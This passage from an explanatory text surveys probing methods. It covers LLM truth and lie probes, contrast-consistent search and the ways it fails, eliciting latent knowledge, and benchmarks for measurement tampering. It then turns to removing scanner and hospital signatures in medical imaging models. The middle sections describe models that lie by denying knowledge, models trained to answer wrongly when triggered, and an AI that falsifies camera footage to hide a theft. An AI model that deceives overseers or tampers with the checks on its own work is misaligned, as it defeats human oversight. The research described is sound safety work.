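A truth probe is a linear probe that predicts whether a statement is true. Researchers give the model statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", and record the activations (numbers) that one layer produces, often at the last word. Like a source probe, it computes a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights fitted to the known answers. If it also classifies new statements correctly, the weights are a candidate for a "truth direction" in the model. But the probe may have learned some other feature that separated the true statements from the false ones in training.

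Adding "not" to the statements is a simple check. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on statements without "not" were nearly perfect on such statements from an early layer onwards. But on negated statements their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. A probe that detects whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would behave this way. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, although it counts any AUC above 0.5 as success.

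Ordinary truth probes need labels, which people can't supply for questions they are unable to answer. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tries to avoid this. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the final word is less prominent. Finally, it trains a probe to give the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

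loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second penalizes a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. The developers of CCS argued that few features other than knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can bring both terms of the contrast-consistent search loss to zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities the probe assigns to the "yes" and "no" versions of a question. The probe could set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. Both terms would then be zero for every question, although the probe's output would not depend on the correct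 answer. The loss therefore cannot single out truth, and which feature the probe learns depends on what is prominent in the activations.

In their experiments, CCS and two simpler methods that also use no labels could tell whether a film review was positive. The researchers then ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and the simpler methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes did the same, and only their random starting values determined which ones.

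In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion, not the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, because each text ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", the probes may instead have detected only whether the last word matched Alice's opinion.

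A third experiment avoided this problem because Alice gave no opinion on the final text. Earlier examples in the prompt showed her answering correctly except when a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for texts about companies, while the simpler methods mostly stayed accurate. The probes may still have detected the answer the language model predicted would come next.

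An ordinary probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, because the added material was usually unrelated to the right answer. Labels give much less protection when a cue and the truth coincide in the training data.

### Cues that coincide with truth

Truth probes often fail on data unlike their training set. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports poor transfer between tasks and concludes that each task has its own direction for truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more mixed results in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Probes transferred well among five types of true and false statement, but a probe trained on one unusual kind of lie had an AUC of only about 0.28 on those five types. A single probe trained on all the types together did well on each. So a widely applicable direction can exist even when training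 on narrow data doesn't find it.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the cues that narrow training data leave in a probe. They count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. Several earlier training sets told the model to be honest in one half of the examples and dishonest in the other, so the instruction alone revealed the label.

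The researchers collected 8,916 responses from three models, some as ordinary assistants and some playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed both the true and the false answers after the same character's instructions, so that the instructions no longer gave the label away. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed, especially in this version. Three further tests each reversed a cue that usually accompanies truth:

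| Cue | How the test reversed it |
|---|---|
| The model finds the statement likely | Earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, so a wrong answer became the likely one |
| The character believes the statement | The instructions gave the character a false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13 |
| The answer follows instructions | The prompt asked for square brackets, and only the wrong answer used them |

All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. But the researchers' own probe, trained on a combination of elementary facts and answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all of them. This is encouraging, but the tests cover only cues the researchers had thought of.

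Wording can also inflate a probe's score. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Some denials are lies, because the model has answered the same question correctly elsewhere. For one model, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, and a rule that checked only for such denials detected lies with an AUC of 0.916. A probe could therefore reach that score without having learned anything about lying.

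Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies with the same wording, "I do not know the answer." For the main model, these were 78 lies and 112 honest replies. They first tried directions calculated from the model's activations while it played deceptive and honest characters. On two of four models, the three main versions of these directions separated lies from honest replies no better than random directions.

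They then built a "knowledge direction" from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They wrote the same denials after all of them and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest replies on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. The design keeps the words of the reply fixed and varies whether the model knows the answer, so it is a version of the second test in the first section. But a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect the type of question.

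### Rewording as a paired measurement

The nearest equivalent to scanning a slide twice is to express one statement in two ways. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typing errors to true and false statements, changed the word order, and translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the correct label. For one version of Llama, probes on the simplest dataset began with an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as the statements became less like ordinary training text, and the pattern was similar across four families of models.

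The researchers trained new probes on the altered statements, so the drop cannot come from applying an old probe to an unfamiliar format. They conclude that the models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to the training data. A simpler explanation for some of the drop could be that the altered text contains less information, since a typing error can obscure a name and an automatic translation can change a claim.

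Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to allow for this. The floor is how well simple parts of the input predict the answer, and the ceiling is how well the whole input can predict it. The probe's score is then placed between them:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on a network that had to combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data had become less informative, while the representation was as good as before. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the range between them before the change and 82% after it. A ceiling for Haller and colleagues' altered statements would help to separate lost knowledge from lost information.

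Translating the input can show that a feature tracks specific words rather than their meaning. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all.

These pairs are still weaker evidence than two scans of a slide. In the notation of the first section, with r for the person or program that rewords a text, the comparisons are

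slide: m(W, a) and m(W, a′)

text: m(W, a) and r(m(W, a))

The second scanner measures the tissue again, but the rewording is based only on the first text, so it preserves the first writer's omissions and errors. It also keeps much of the writer's signature, as the 91.4% accuracy on paraphrases shows, and the rewording program may add its own signature, as the image editors did when they left traces in X-rays. There is also no exact test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

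Some pairs of texts could come closer to rescanning, such as two witnesses' independent accounts of the same event or the outputs of two extraction programs run on the same web page. Mansour and Heckel's collections come from one archive, but their classifier compared different pages. Using the same pages from each collection would show how much of the fingerprint comes from processing alone.

### Sparse features as dataset auditors

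All these checks begin with a suspected cue. Sparse autoencoders might reveal unsuspected ones, because each feature comes with examples of the text that activates it. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this as part of a larger comparison on 113 classification datasets. As ordinary detectors, the sparse features did not consistently improve results when added to a set of standard methods, even with few examples or unbalanced classes.

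They did reveal flaws in two datasets. One contained text by people and by ChatGPT, and a feature that responded mainly to full stops could tell the two kinds of text apart with an AUC of 0.82. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. This difference probably comes from how the dataset was assembled, so a detector that relied on it could fail on text from elsewhere.

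The other dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that responded to ungrammatical text often failed to match the labels, and many of the mismatched sentences really were ungrammatical. The researchers used three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. An earlier check by native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the extra disagreement may come from standards of grammar that the language models share.

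A plain classifier also exposed both flaws. For the ChatGPT dataset, the researchers ran a logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. For CoLA, the classifier flagged many of the same mislabelled sentences. But the researchers had already found the flaws with sparse features, so they knew what to look for when they tried the plain classifier. The comparison shows that the simpler tool can confirm such flaws, but it is weaker evidence that the tool would have uncovered them on its own.

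Sparse features have the practical advantage that an autoencoder can list several cues separately, while a single classifier combines every useful cue into one score. For example, one feature that responded to strings of numbers helped identify headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78. A person still has to judge whether such a cue is relevant, but it is easy to see that strings of numbers have little to do with Obama.

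### What is there and what the camera will show

A model's training target can be a record. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault in which an AI system protects a diamond. A predictor receives video from the vault's camera and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people.

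Some actions could let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place, so the world W would change while the record X looked the same. An X-ray classifier could not detect such a change, because its only input is the film. The predictor also receives the list of actions, and to predict the video correctly it must somehow account for the tampering. The problem is to extract that information from the predictor.

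One approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would fit those answers equally well. The "direct translator" reports the diamond's location as represented in the predictor's internal state. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

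| Case | Diamond | Video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | present | diamond | "present" | "present" |
| Obvious theft | gone | empty stand | "gone" | "gone" |
| Theft with hidden tampering | gone | diamond | "gone" | "present" |

Training can include the first two cases but not the third, because nobody would know its right label. The pictures of stars and moons left the same ambiguity. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better because it copies their mistakes.

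More cameras would make tampering harder, but a sufficiently capable system might still find a way to falsify all the footage. Christiano and colleagues therefore do not want to rely on extra cameras, and are looking for a method that works even in the worst case. Their argument shows that the human simulator is possible, but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

### Detecting measurement tampering

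Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied this problem experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example has a text and several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements are all correct in a trusted set, but in an untrusted set they are sometimes all positive even though the outcome did not occur. The task is to rank these "fake positives" below real ones without using any true labels from the untrusted set.

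In one of the four datasets, the text is a short computer program that may remove a diamond from a simulated vault. Three measurements check the shine of the vault's contents, their hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". A program can pass all three checks without the diamond by leaving a hard rock in its place and rewriting the shine and description checks. The other three datasets use stories about an AI system with a profit target, edited texts, and functions that may pass their tests without being correct.

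Several of the methods start from a model trained to predict the measurements. One of them uses cases where the measurements disagree. If the shine check reports a diamond and the hardness check does not, something has probably interfered with one of them. The method trains a probe to distinguish these cases from ones where tampering is known to be absent or unsuccessful. The aim is for the probe to also detect tampering that succeeds completely.

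This method did best on the stories and beat simple baselines on the edited texts, but fell well short of a classifier trained on the true labels. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to that classifier. No method did well on the functions, where the model could not predict even the measurements accurately. The researchers wrote the tampering into the examples, so the results may not carry over to a system that discovers its own ways to tamper.

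The later paper *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers could usually recover the right answer even when the model's output was wrong. This is encouraging for direct translation, but a fixed keyword is a much simpler cause of error than a plan that fools a camera.

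In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried to detect such faults without knowing the right answers. They flagged cases where the model's internal activity differed greatly from its activity on trusted examples. The detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. Johnston and colleagues think the approach may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better ways of testing them.

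## Removing the signature, and designs that cannot separate it

Finding an apparatus signature in a model's features leaves open whether the model's answers depend on it. One way to find out is to remove the signature and test the model again, preferably at hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Each possible result has an obvious interpretation and at least one alternative:

| AUC at new hospitals after removal | Obvious interpretation | Alternative |
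|---|---|---|
| Rises | The model used the signature, which caused errors there | Simpler features are easier to learn from, whatever the researchers removed |
| Stays the same | The model did not need the signature | The removal was incomplete, or the model found another trace of the same apparatus |
| Falls | The signature helped at the new hospitals too | The removal also took away signs of disease |

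As with the scanner-related features masked in EXPOSE, a useful control is to remove a random part of the embedding of the same size.

### Shifting and rescaling by site

ComBat comes from gene research, where laboratories process samples in batches and each batch distorts the measurements. It treats each feature separately and assumes that

value = average + disease effect + site shift + site spread × noise

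The program first estimates the average and the disease effect. From what remains, it estimates how far each site shifts the feature and how much it stretches the spread. Small sites give unreliable estimates, so ComBat pulls these towards the typical values across all features. It then reverses the distortion:

corrected value = average + disease effect + (value − average − disease effect − site shift) / site spread

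Suppose the average is 10, and a site adds 3 and doubles the spread. After correction, a healthy patient's value of 15 becomes 10 + (15 − 10 − 3)/2 = 11.

ComBat needs a batch of records from each site, so it cannot correct the first patient from a new hospital. It also assumes that a site shifts everyone's value equally, but one scanner in the brain-age study affected some people's estimates more than others'.

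### Training against a site classifier

Adversarial training changes the features themselves. A site classifier learns to name the hospital from the features, while the network that produces the features learns to minimise

diagnosis error − λ × site error

Because of the minus sign, training favors features that make the site classifier fail, and λ sets how strongly. In practice, a gradient reversal layer reverses the sign of the site classifier's gradient before passing it back to the network. The added layer that suppressed compression traces in photographs worked similarly.

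Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, applied this method to frozen pathology models by training a small adapter on their embeddings. The adapter made the hospital much harder to predict and maintained or improved disease classification, particularly on data from outside the training hospitals. We would expect this if hospital traces had been causing errors.

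A site classifier can fail because the features no longer encode which hospital the data came from, or because they have changed in a way that defeats only that classifier. A new, more flexible probe trained afterwards helps to distinguish the two cases. Training features to defeat a site classifier can also penalise a correct feature, since even a perfect pneumonia feature helps to predict the hospital when pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. Comparing hospitals only among patients with the same diagnosis avoids this problem.

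### Linear concept erasure

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) has an exact guarantee. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a group better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average embedding. A linear score's average over a group equals the score of the group's average embedding, so groups with the same average embedding get the same average score.

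The simplest case has two hospitals and an embedding whose numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Let x̄ be the overall average and u the direction from one hospital's average to the other's, scaled to length 1. The erased embedding is

r(x) = x − [u · (x − x̄)] u

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and a patient lies at (2, 1) relative to the average. The patient's position along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the formula subtracts 2u = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two hospitals then have the same average. If the numbers are correlated, LEACE first rescales the data to make them uncorrelated with equal variance, then removes the direction and reverses the rescaling. Of all linear edits that meet the guarantee, this changes the embeddings least.

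Erasing u directly tests whether a fixed linear classifier uses that direction. If the classifier computes w · x, erasing u changes a patient's score by −(w · u)[u · (x − x̄)]. When w · u is zero, the classifier ignores the hospital information that the embedding encodes along u. Training a new classifier on the erased embeddings instead tests whether a classifier can do without that direction.

LEACE's guarantee can damage a diagnosis. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, of which 3,196 showed a collapsed lung and 1,423 a chest tube. The tube is part of the treatment, but the algebra would be the same for a scanner. About 88% of films with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. An ideal linear score would average 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, whether or not a tube was present,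 so it would average 0.88 on films with a tube and 0.11 on the rest. LEACE requires these two averages to be equal. If the gap between sick and healthy stays at 1 within each group, the score on films with a tube must fall by 0.77 relative to the rest. A collapsed lung with a tube then averages only 0.23 more than a healthy lung without one.

He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable. If the attribute and the disease are associated, a linear score cannot have equal averages with and without the attribute, carry information about the disease, and also be free of the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. They therefore tried a second version, which equalises the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. The table shows AUCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays:

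| What the classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (linear classifier) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung (small neural network) | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among films with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Of the 0.176 drop under LEACE, 0.134 disappears when the erasure accounts for the diagnosis, with no loss of protection in the last row. Using LEACE as a removal test could therefore exaggerate how heavily the diagnosis relied on the tube. Neither version removes the tube from the embeddings. A neural network loses little either way, because it can recover information that the linear edit only hides.

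Subtracting the part of a feature that a linear formula predicts from the attribute, as Kim and colleagues did with patient characteristics, can even make the attribute easier to detect. The subtraction closes the gap between films with and without a tube by shifting the two groups by different amounts. Much of that gap comes from the disease, so the shift opens a new gap between films with and without a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. In He and colleagues' tests, the subtraction raised a neural network's AUC for detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142.

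These losses depend on how strongly the attribute is associated with the disease. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly associated, the losses from LEACE were small and increased with the strength of the association.

### Fine-tuning pathology models

Fine-tuning, or further training, can alter every layer of a model. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* applied one recipe to ten pathology models and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Every model improved, including these six:

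| Model | PathoROB index | Predicting gene activity (correlation) | Whole-slide tasks (average score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.476 → 0.630 | 0.366 → 0.383 | 53.3 → 55.0 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 0.375 → 0.394 | 54.1 → 55.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 → 0.885 | 0.388 → 0.410 | 54.5 → 56.7 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 0.414 → 0.429 | 55.6 → 57.3 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 0.403 → 0.414 | 55.4 → 56.8 |
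| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 → 0.918 | 0.420 → 0.418 | 54.0 → 55.8 |

The fine-tuning also changed how the model represented images from hospitals that had not contributed to it. Before fine-tuning, an automatic grouping of Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph node patches from five Dutch centres partly matched the centres (0.46, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance) but matched the presence of cancer no better than chance (0.00). After fine-tuning, the scores were 0.01 for centre and 0.67 for cancer.

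*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports a 43% gain in performance. That figure matches the average fall in the models' summed ranks across three sets of tasks, while the scores themselves rose by a few percent. According to the paper, traces of the apparatus act as noise and as shortcuts, so removing them leaves a cleaner signal. Further training on tissue images might also help for other reasons. Repeating the training with pairs of images from a single scanner would test this, but as of September 2026 the paper had not disclosed its training objective or data.

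That second paper introduces an open method called SPECTRA. Each training step uses images of 900 tissue locations, each captured under two combinations of scanner and stain. For each image from the first combination, the model must find the same location among the 900 images from the second. All the candidates share a scanner and stain, so recognising the apparatus cannot help the model find the match. The method trains small added components, equivalent to less than 5% of the model's parameters.

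All seven models improved on average at predicting gene activity and on 38 whole-slide tasks. The gains in PathoROB's index are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used that index to choose when to stop training. Four models became worse calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities matched outcomes less well.

Accuracy also fell on one set of cancer images from TCGA, in 20 of 21 combinations of seven models and three kinds of classifier. The average drop in those 20 was five points. SPECTRA may have removed a shortcut that had inflated the earlier scores, or it may have removed real signs of cancer. The paper acknowledges that its experiments cannot distinguish these explanations.

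Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, also trained an adapter, but used heavily altered images instead of matched scans. Across three tissue collections, the original models performed worse on external data and often encoded which dataset an image came from. The adapted features showed fewer signs of the dataset, and the researchers suggest these features may also be more robust.

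### Testing at held-out sites

If a drop like the one on TCGA comes from losing a shortcut, the altered model should do at least as well as the original at hospitals where the shortcut fails. Held-out-site testing checks this by leaving one hospital out of training, testing on its records, and repeating this for each hospital.

A drop in the model's score at the new hospital is direct evidence of harm there, but the cause may be different patients, labels or machines. Zech and colleagues found a significant drop in three of their five comparisons between internal and external films. They note that the score can also rise, for example when a model trained on noisy labels is tested on clear cases that a physician chose and labelled. Testing the model before and after removing the signature helps, because the patients and labels are the same in both tests.

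The AUC alone can miss harm because it measures only the order of the scores. Zech and colleagues also compared predicted probabilities with actual pneumonia rates. In a well-calibrated model, the actual rate rises in step with the predicted probability, giving a slope of 1. The slope was 0.047 when the Mount Sinai network scored NIH films and 10.4 when the NIH network scored Mount Sinai films. The large difference in pneumonia rates could produce such slopes even if neither network had used information from the apparatus.

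A model whose score stays steady across hospitals may still be using the signature, because some links, such as the one between portable machines and severe illness, hold at many hospitals.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Removal compares two versions of a model. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, made a whole series. Their main attribute was the patient's age, and the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs. The procedure has four steps:

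1. Train one network to predict both the disease and the age, using shared features.
2. Multiply the corrections from the age task by a chosen number before they reach the shared features. A positive number strengthens the encoding of age, zero leaves it alone, and a negative number weakens it, as in adversarial training.
3. Freeze each network and measure the encoding by how accurately a linear probe predicts age.
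4. Measure how much the rates of detected cases and false alarms change with age, and check whether this unevenness follows the strength of the encoding.

The researchers used 25 multipliers and trained five networks with each. They did this for the original NIH data and for two altered selections of it:

| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without fluid | Rank correlation between the probe's error and unevenness |
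|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | close to zero | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means the networks that encoded age less were also less uneven. Using age therefore contributed to the unevenness in the original data, and contributed much more in the biased data.

The networks also show why a probe cannot measure harm. Among networks whose age probe was off by 8.5 to 9.5 years on average, performance varied by about 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and 47% after biased training, even though the features revealed age equally well in both groups.

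In a skin-disease classifier, performance on acne varied strongly with age, and patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. The correlation was −0.18 and not significant (p = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. The evidence that this case differs from the X-rays is weak, because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut there.

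Researchers could test for a scanner signature by replacing age with the scanner and comparing error rates between machines. Because every network in the series is newly trained, the result would apply to the training procedure and would not establish what one finished model does. Brown and colleagues add that the method detects a shortcut without measuring its size, and that it works only if the multipliers produce networks that differ widely in how strongly they encode the attribute being tested.

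### When scanner and disease coincide

All these methods need some records in which the apparatus and the disease come apart. Suppose hospital A has one scanner and only sick patients, while hospital B has another scanner and only healthy ones:

| | Hospital A, scanner 1 | Hospital B, scanner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 500 | 0 |
| Healthy | 0 | 500 |

The rule "sick if the lungs show disease" and the rule "sick if the image came from scanner 1" both classify all 1,000 patients correctly. Testing on new patients from the same hospitals would not distinguish the two rules.

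For a single feature, let D be 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, and let S be 1 for scanner 1 and 0 for scanner 2. If each adds a fixed amount, then

average feature = μ + βD + γS

where β is the effect of the disease and γ the effect of the scanner. In these data D always equals S, so the equation becomes

average feature = μ + (β + γ)D

If the feature averages 5 units higher at hospital A, then β + γ = 5. The disease may account for all 5 units, the scanner may account for all 5, or the disease may add 8 while the scanner subtracts 3. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not separate the two effects.

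Removal methods have the same limit. If ComBat's model has no disease term, it subtracts the full 5 units, including any part caused by the disease. If the user adds a disease term to preserve that part, the data cannot determine how much to preserve. With LEACE and adversarial training, hiding the hospital also hides the diagnosis because the two labels are identical.

*Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* describes experiments in which each batch contains a single treatment as extreme but not rare. The early COVID-19 collections had this design. In TCGA, each site code stands for one institution and one cancer, so the code determines the cancer. An institution that supplied samples of several cancers has several codes, and grouping these codes by institution restores some overlap.

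### When correction invents a difference

A little overlap makes the site and disease effects separable, but it can also give false confidence. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* (Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig, 2015) analyses what happens when researchers remove site effects, preserve the disease effect, and then treat the corrected data as if they came from one site.

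Suppose hospital A has 90 sick and 10 healthy patients, and hospital B has 10 sick and 90 healthy. Only comparisons within a hospital can separate disease from site, and their precision depends on

effective size = 1 / (1/number sick + 1/number healthy)

This is 1/(1/90 + 1/10) = 9 for each hospital, or 18 in total. An analyst who ignores the hospitals compares 100 sick patients with 100 healthy ones and calculates 1/(1/100 + 1/100) = 50, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(50/18), or about 1.7.

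The missing uncertainty comes from the correction. Any error in the estimated site shift moves the corrected values for all of a hospital's patients together. Because hospital A's patients are mostly sick, that error looks like an effect of the disease. Adding patients in the same proportions does not help, since both effective sizes grow together.

Nygaard and colleagues replaced the data in an example from ComBat's documentation with random numbers. The groups had no real differences, yet the analysis gave too many small p-values. The researchers also reanalysed an experiment that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. After ComBat corrected the data for batch effects while preserving the treatment effect, 2,011 genes appeared to differ between the drugs. When the statistical model included the batches directly, only 11 did.

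*Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* calls this second approach a one-step method because it does the correction and the analysis together. It accounts for the uncertainty about the batches, but it still needs overlap. When the features are used to train and test a classifier, giving ComBat the test patients' diagnoses to preserve the disease effect creates another risk, because the corrected features may then contain information about the diagnoses the classifier is meant to predict.

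### Data that break the tie

The easiest remedy is often to fill one of the empty cells in the two-by-two table. If hospital A also scans healthy people, comparing them with its sick patients gives β, because the scanner is the same. Subtracting β from the total difference then gives γ. This assumes that the scanner affects sick and healthy people equally, which can be checked only with data from all four cells.

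Scanning the same volunteers or slides on both machines measures the scanner effect, γ. Subtracting γ from the difference between the two hospitals leaves the disease effect, β. A third hospital also helps if it scans both sick and healthy patients on the same type of scanner as one of the first two and its other procedures are similar.

The new cells also need enough records. In He and colleagues' X-rays, only about 100 training films showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to reliably estimate a direction in a 768-number embedding. Among films without a collapsed lung, a linear classifier detected the tube with an AUC of 0.651 after erasure within each diagnosis, compared with 0.608 after ordinary LEACE.

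### When the apparatus is informative

Even with enough data to identify the signature, removing it may be the wrong choice if it carries information about the patient, as the use of a portable X-ray machine does. Similarly, Agniel and colleagues reported in 2018 that the timing of laboratory tests predicted survival, often better than the results did.

*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains how this can happen. Hospitals take routine blood samples early in the morning so the results are ready for doctors' rounds. A test at another hour often means someone is worried about the patient. Researchers can mistake the effects of such routines for biology. For example, they first attributed a daily cycle in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body's internal clock, but later work traced at least part of it to more frequent testing of the sickest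 patients.

The number of tests a patient has also reflects how sick they are. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that, among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care, those with severe, life-threatening disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients. A study that keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore tend to include sicker patients.

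The case for letting a model use such information is that it improves predictions wherever the same practice holds. Brown and colleagues make this argument for patient characteristics, which can legitimately guide risk estimates if they are linked to disease in the population where the model will be used. Ignoring them may reduce clinical performance. A hospital predicting which patients will die has little reason to discard the hour of a blood test if knowing it improves the predictions.

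The argument against using cues such as chest tubes and portable machines for diagnosis is that they mostly reflect what doctors already know, as Zech and colleagues warn. The accuracy of a network that relies on them also depends on current practice, and would change if the hospital began using portable machines for everyone.

When a model's output includes information the doctor already has, the doctor may count that information twice. In the invented hospital from the first section, 40% of patients at the portable machine and 25% of all patients have pneumonia. For a film from the portable machine that shows a shadow, the model reports 67%, which already allows for the machine. That is odds of 2 to 1, six times the odds for an average patient (1 to 3). A doctor who treats that factor of six as evidence from the lungs alone, and applies it to the 40% starting risk of a portable-machine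 patient, gets 80% instead of 67%.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the purpose of the score. A hospital that acts on the score automatically may want it to include everything that predicts the outcome, but a doctor who combines the score with other knowledge needs to know what it already includes. One solution is to train the image model to ignore the machine, and then to add each machine's starting risk as a separate, visible number. The hospital can update that number when its practice changes, without retraining the image model.
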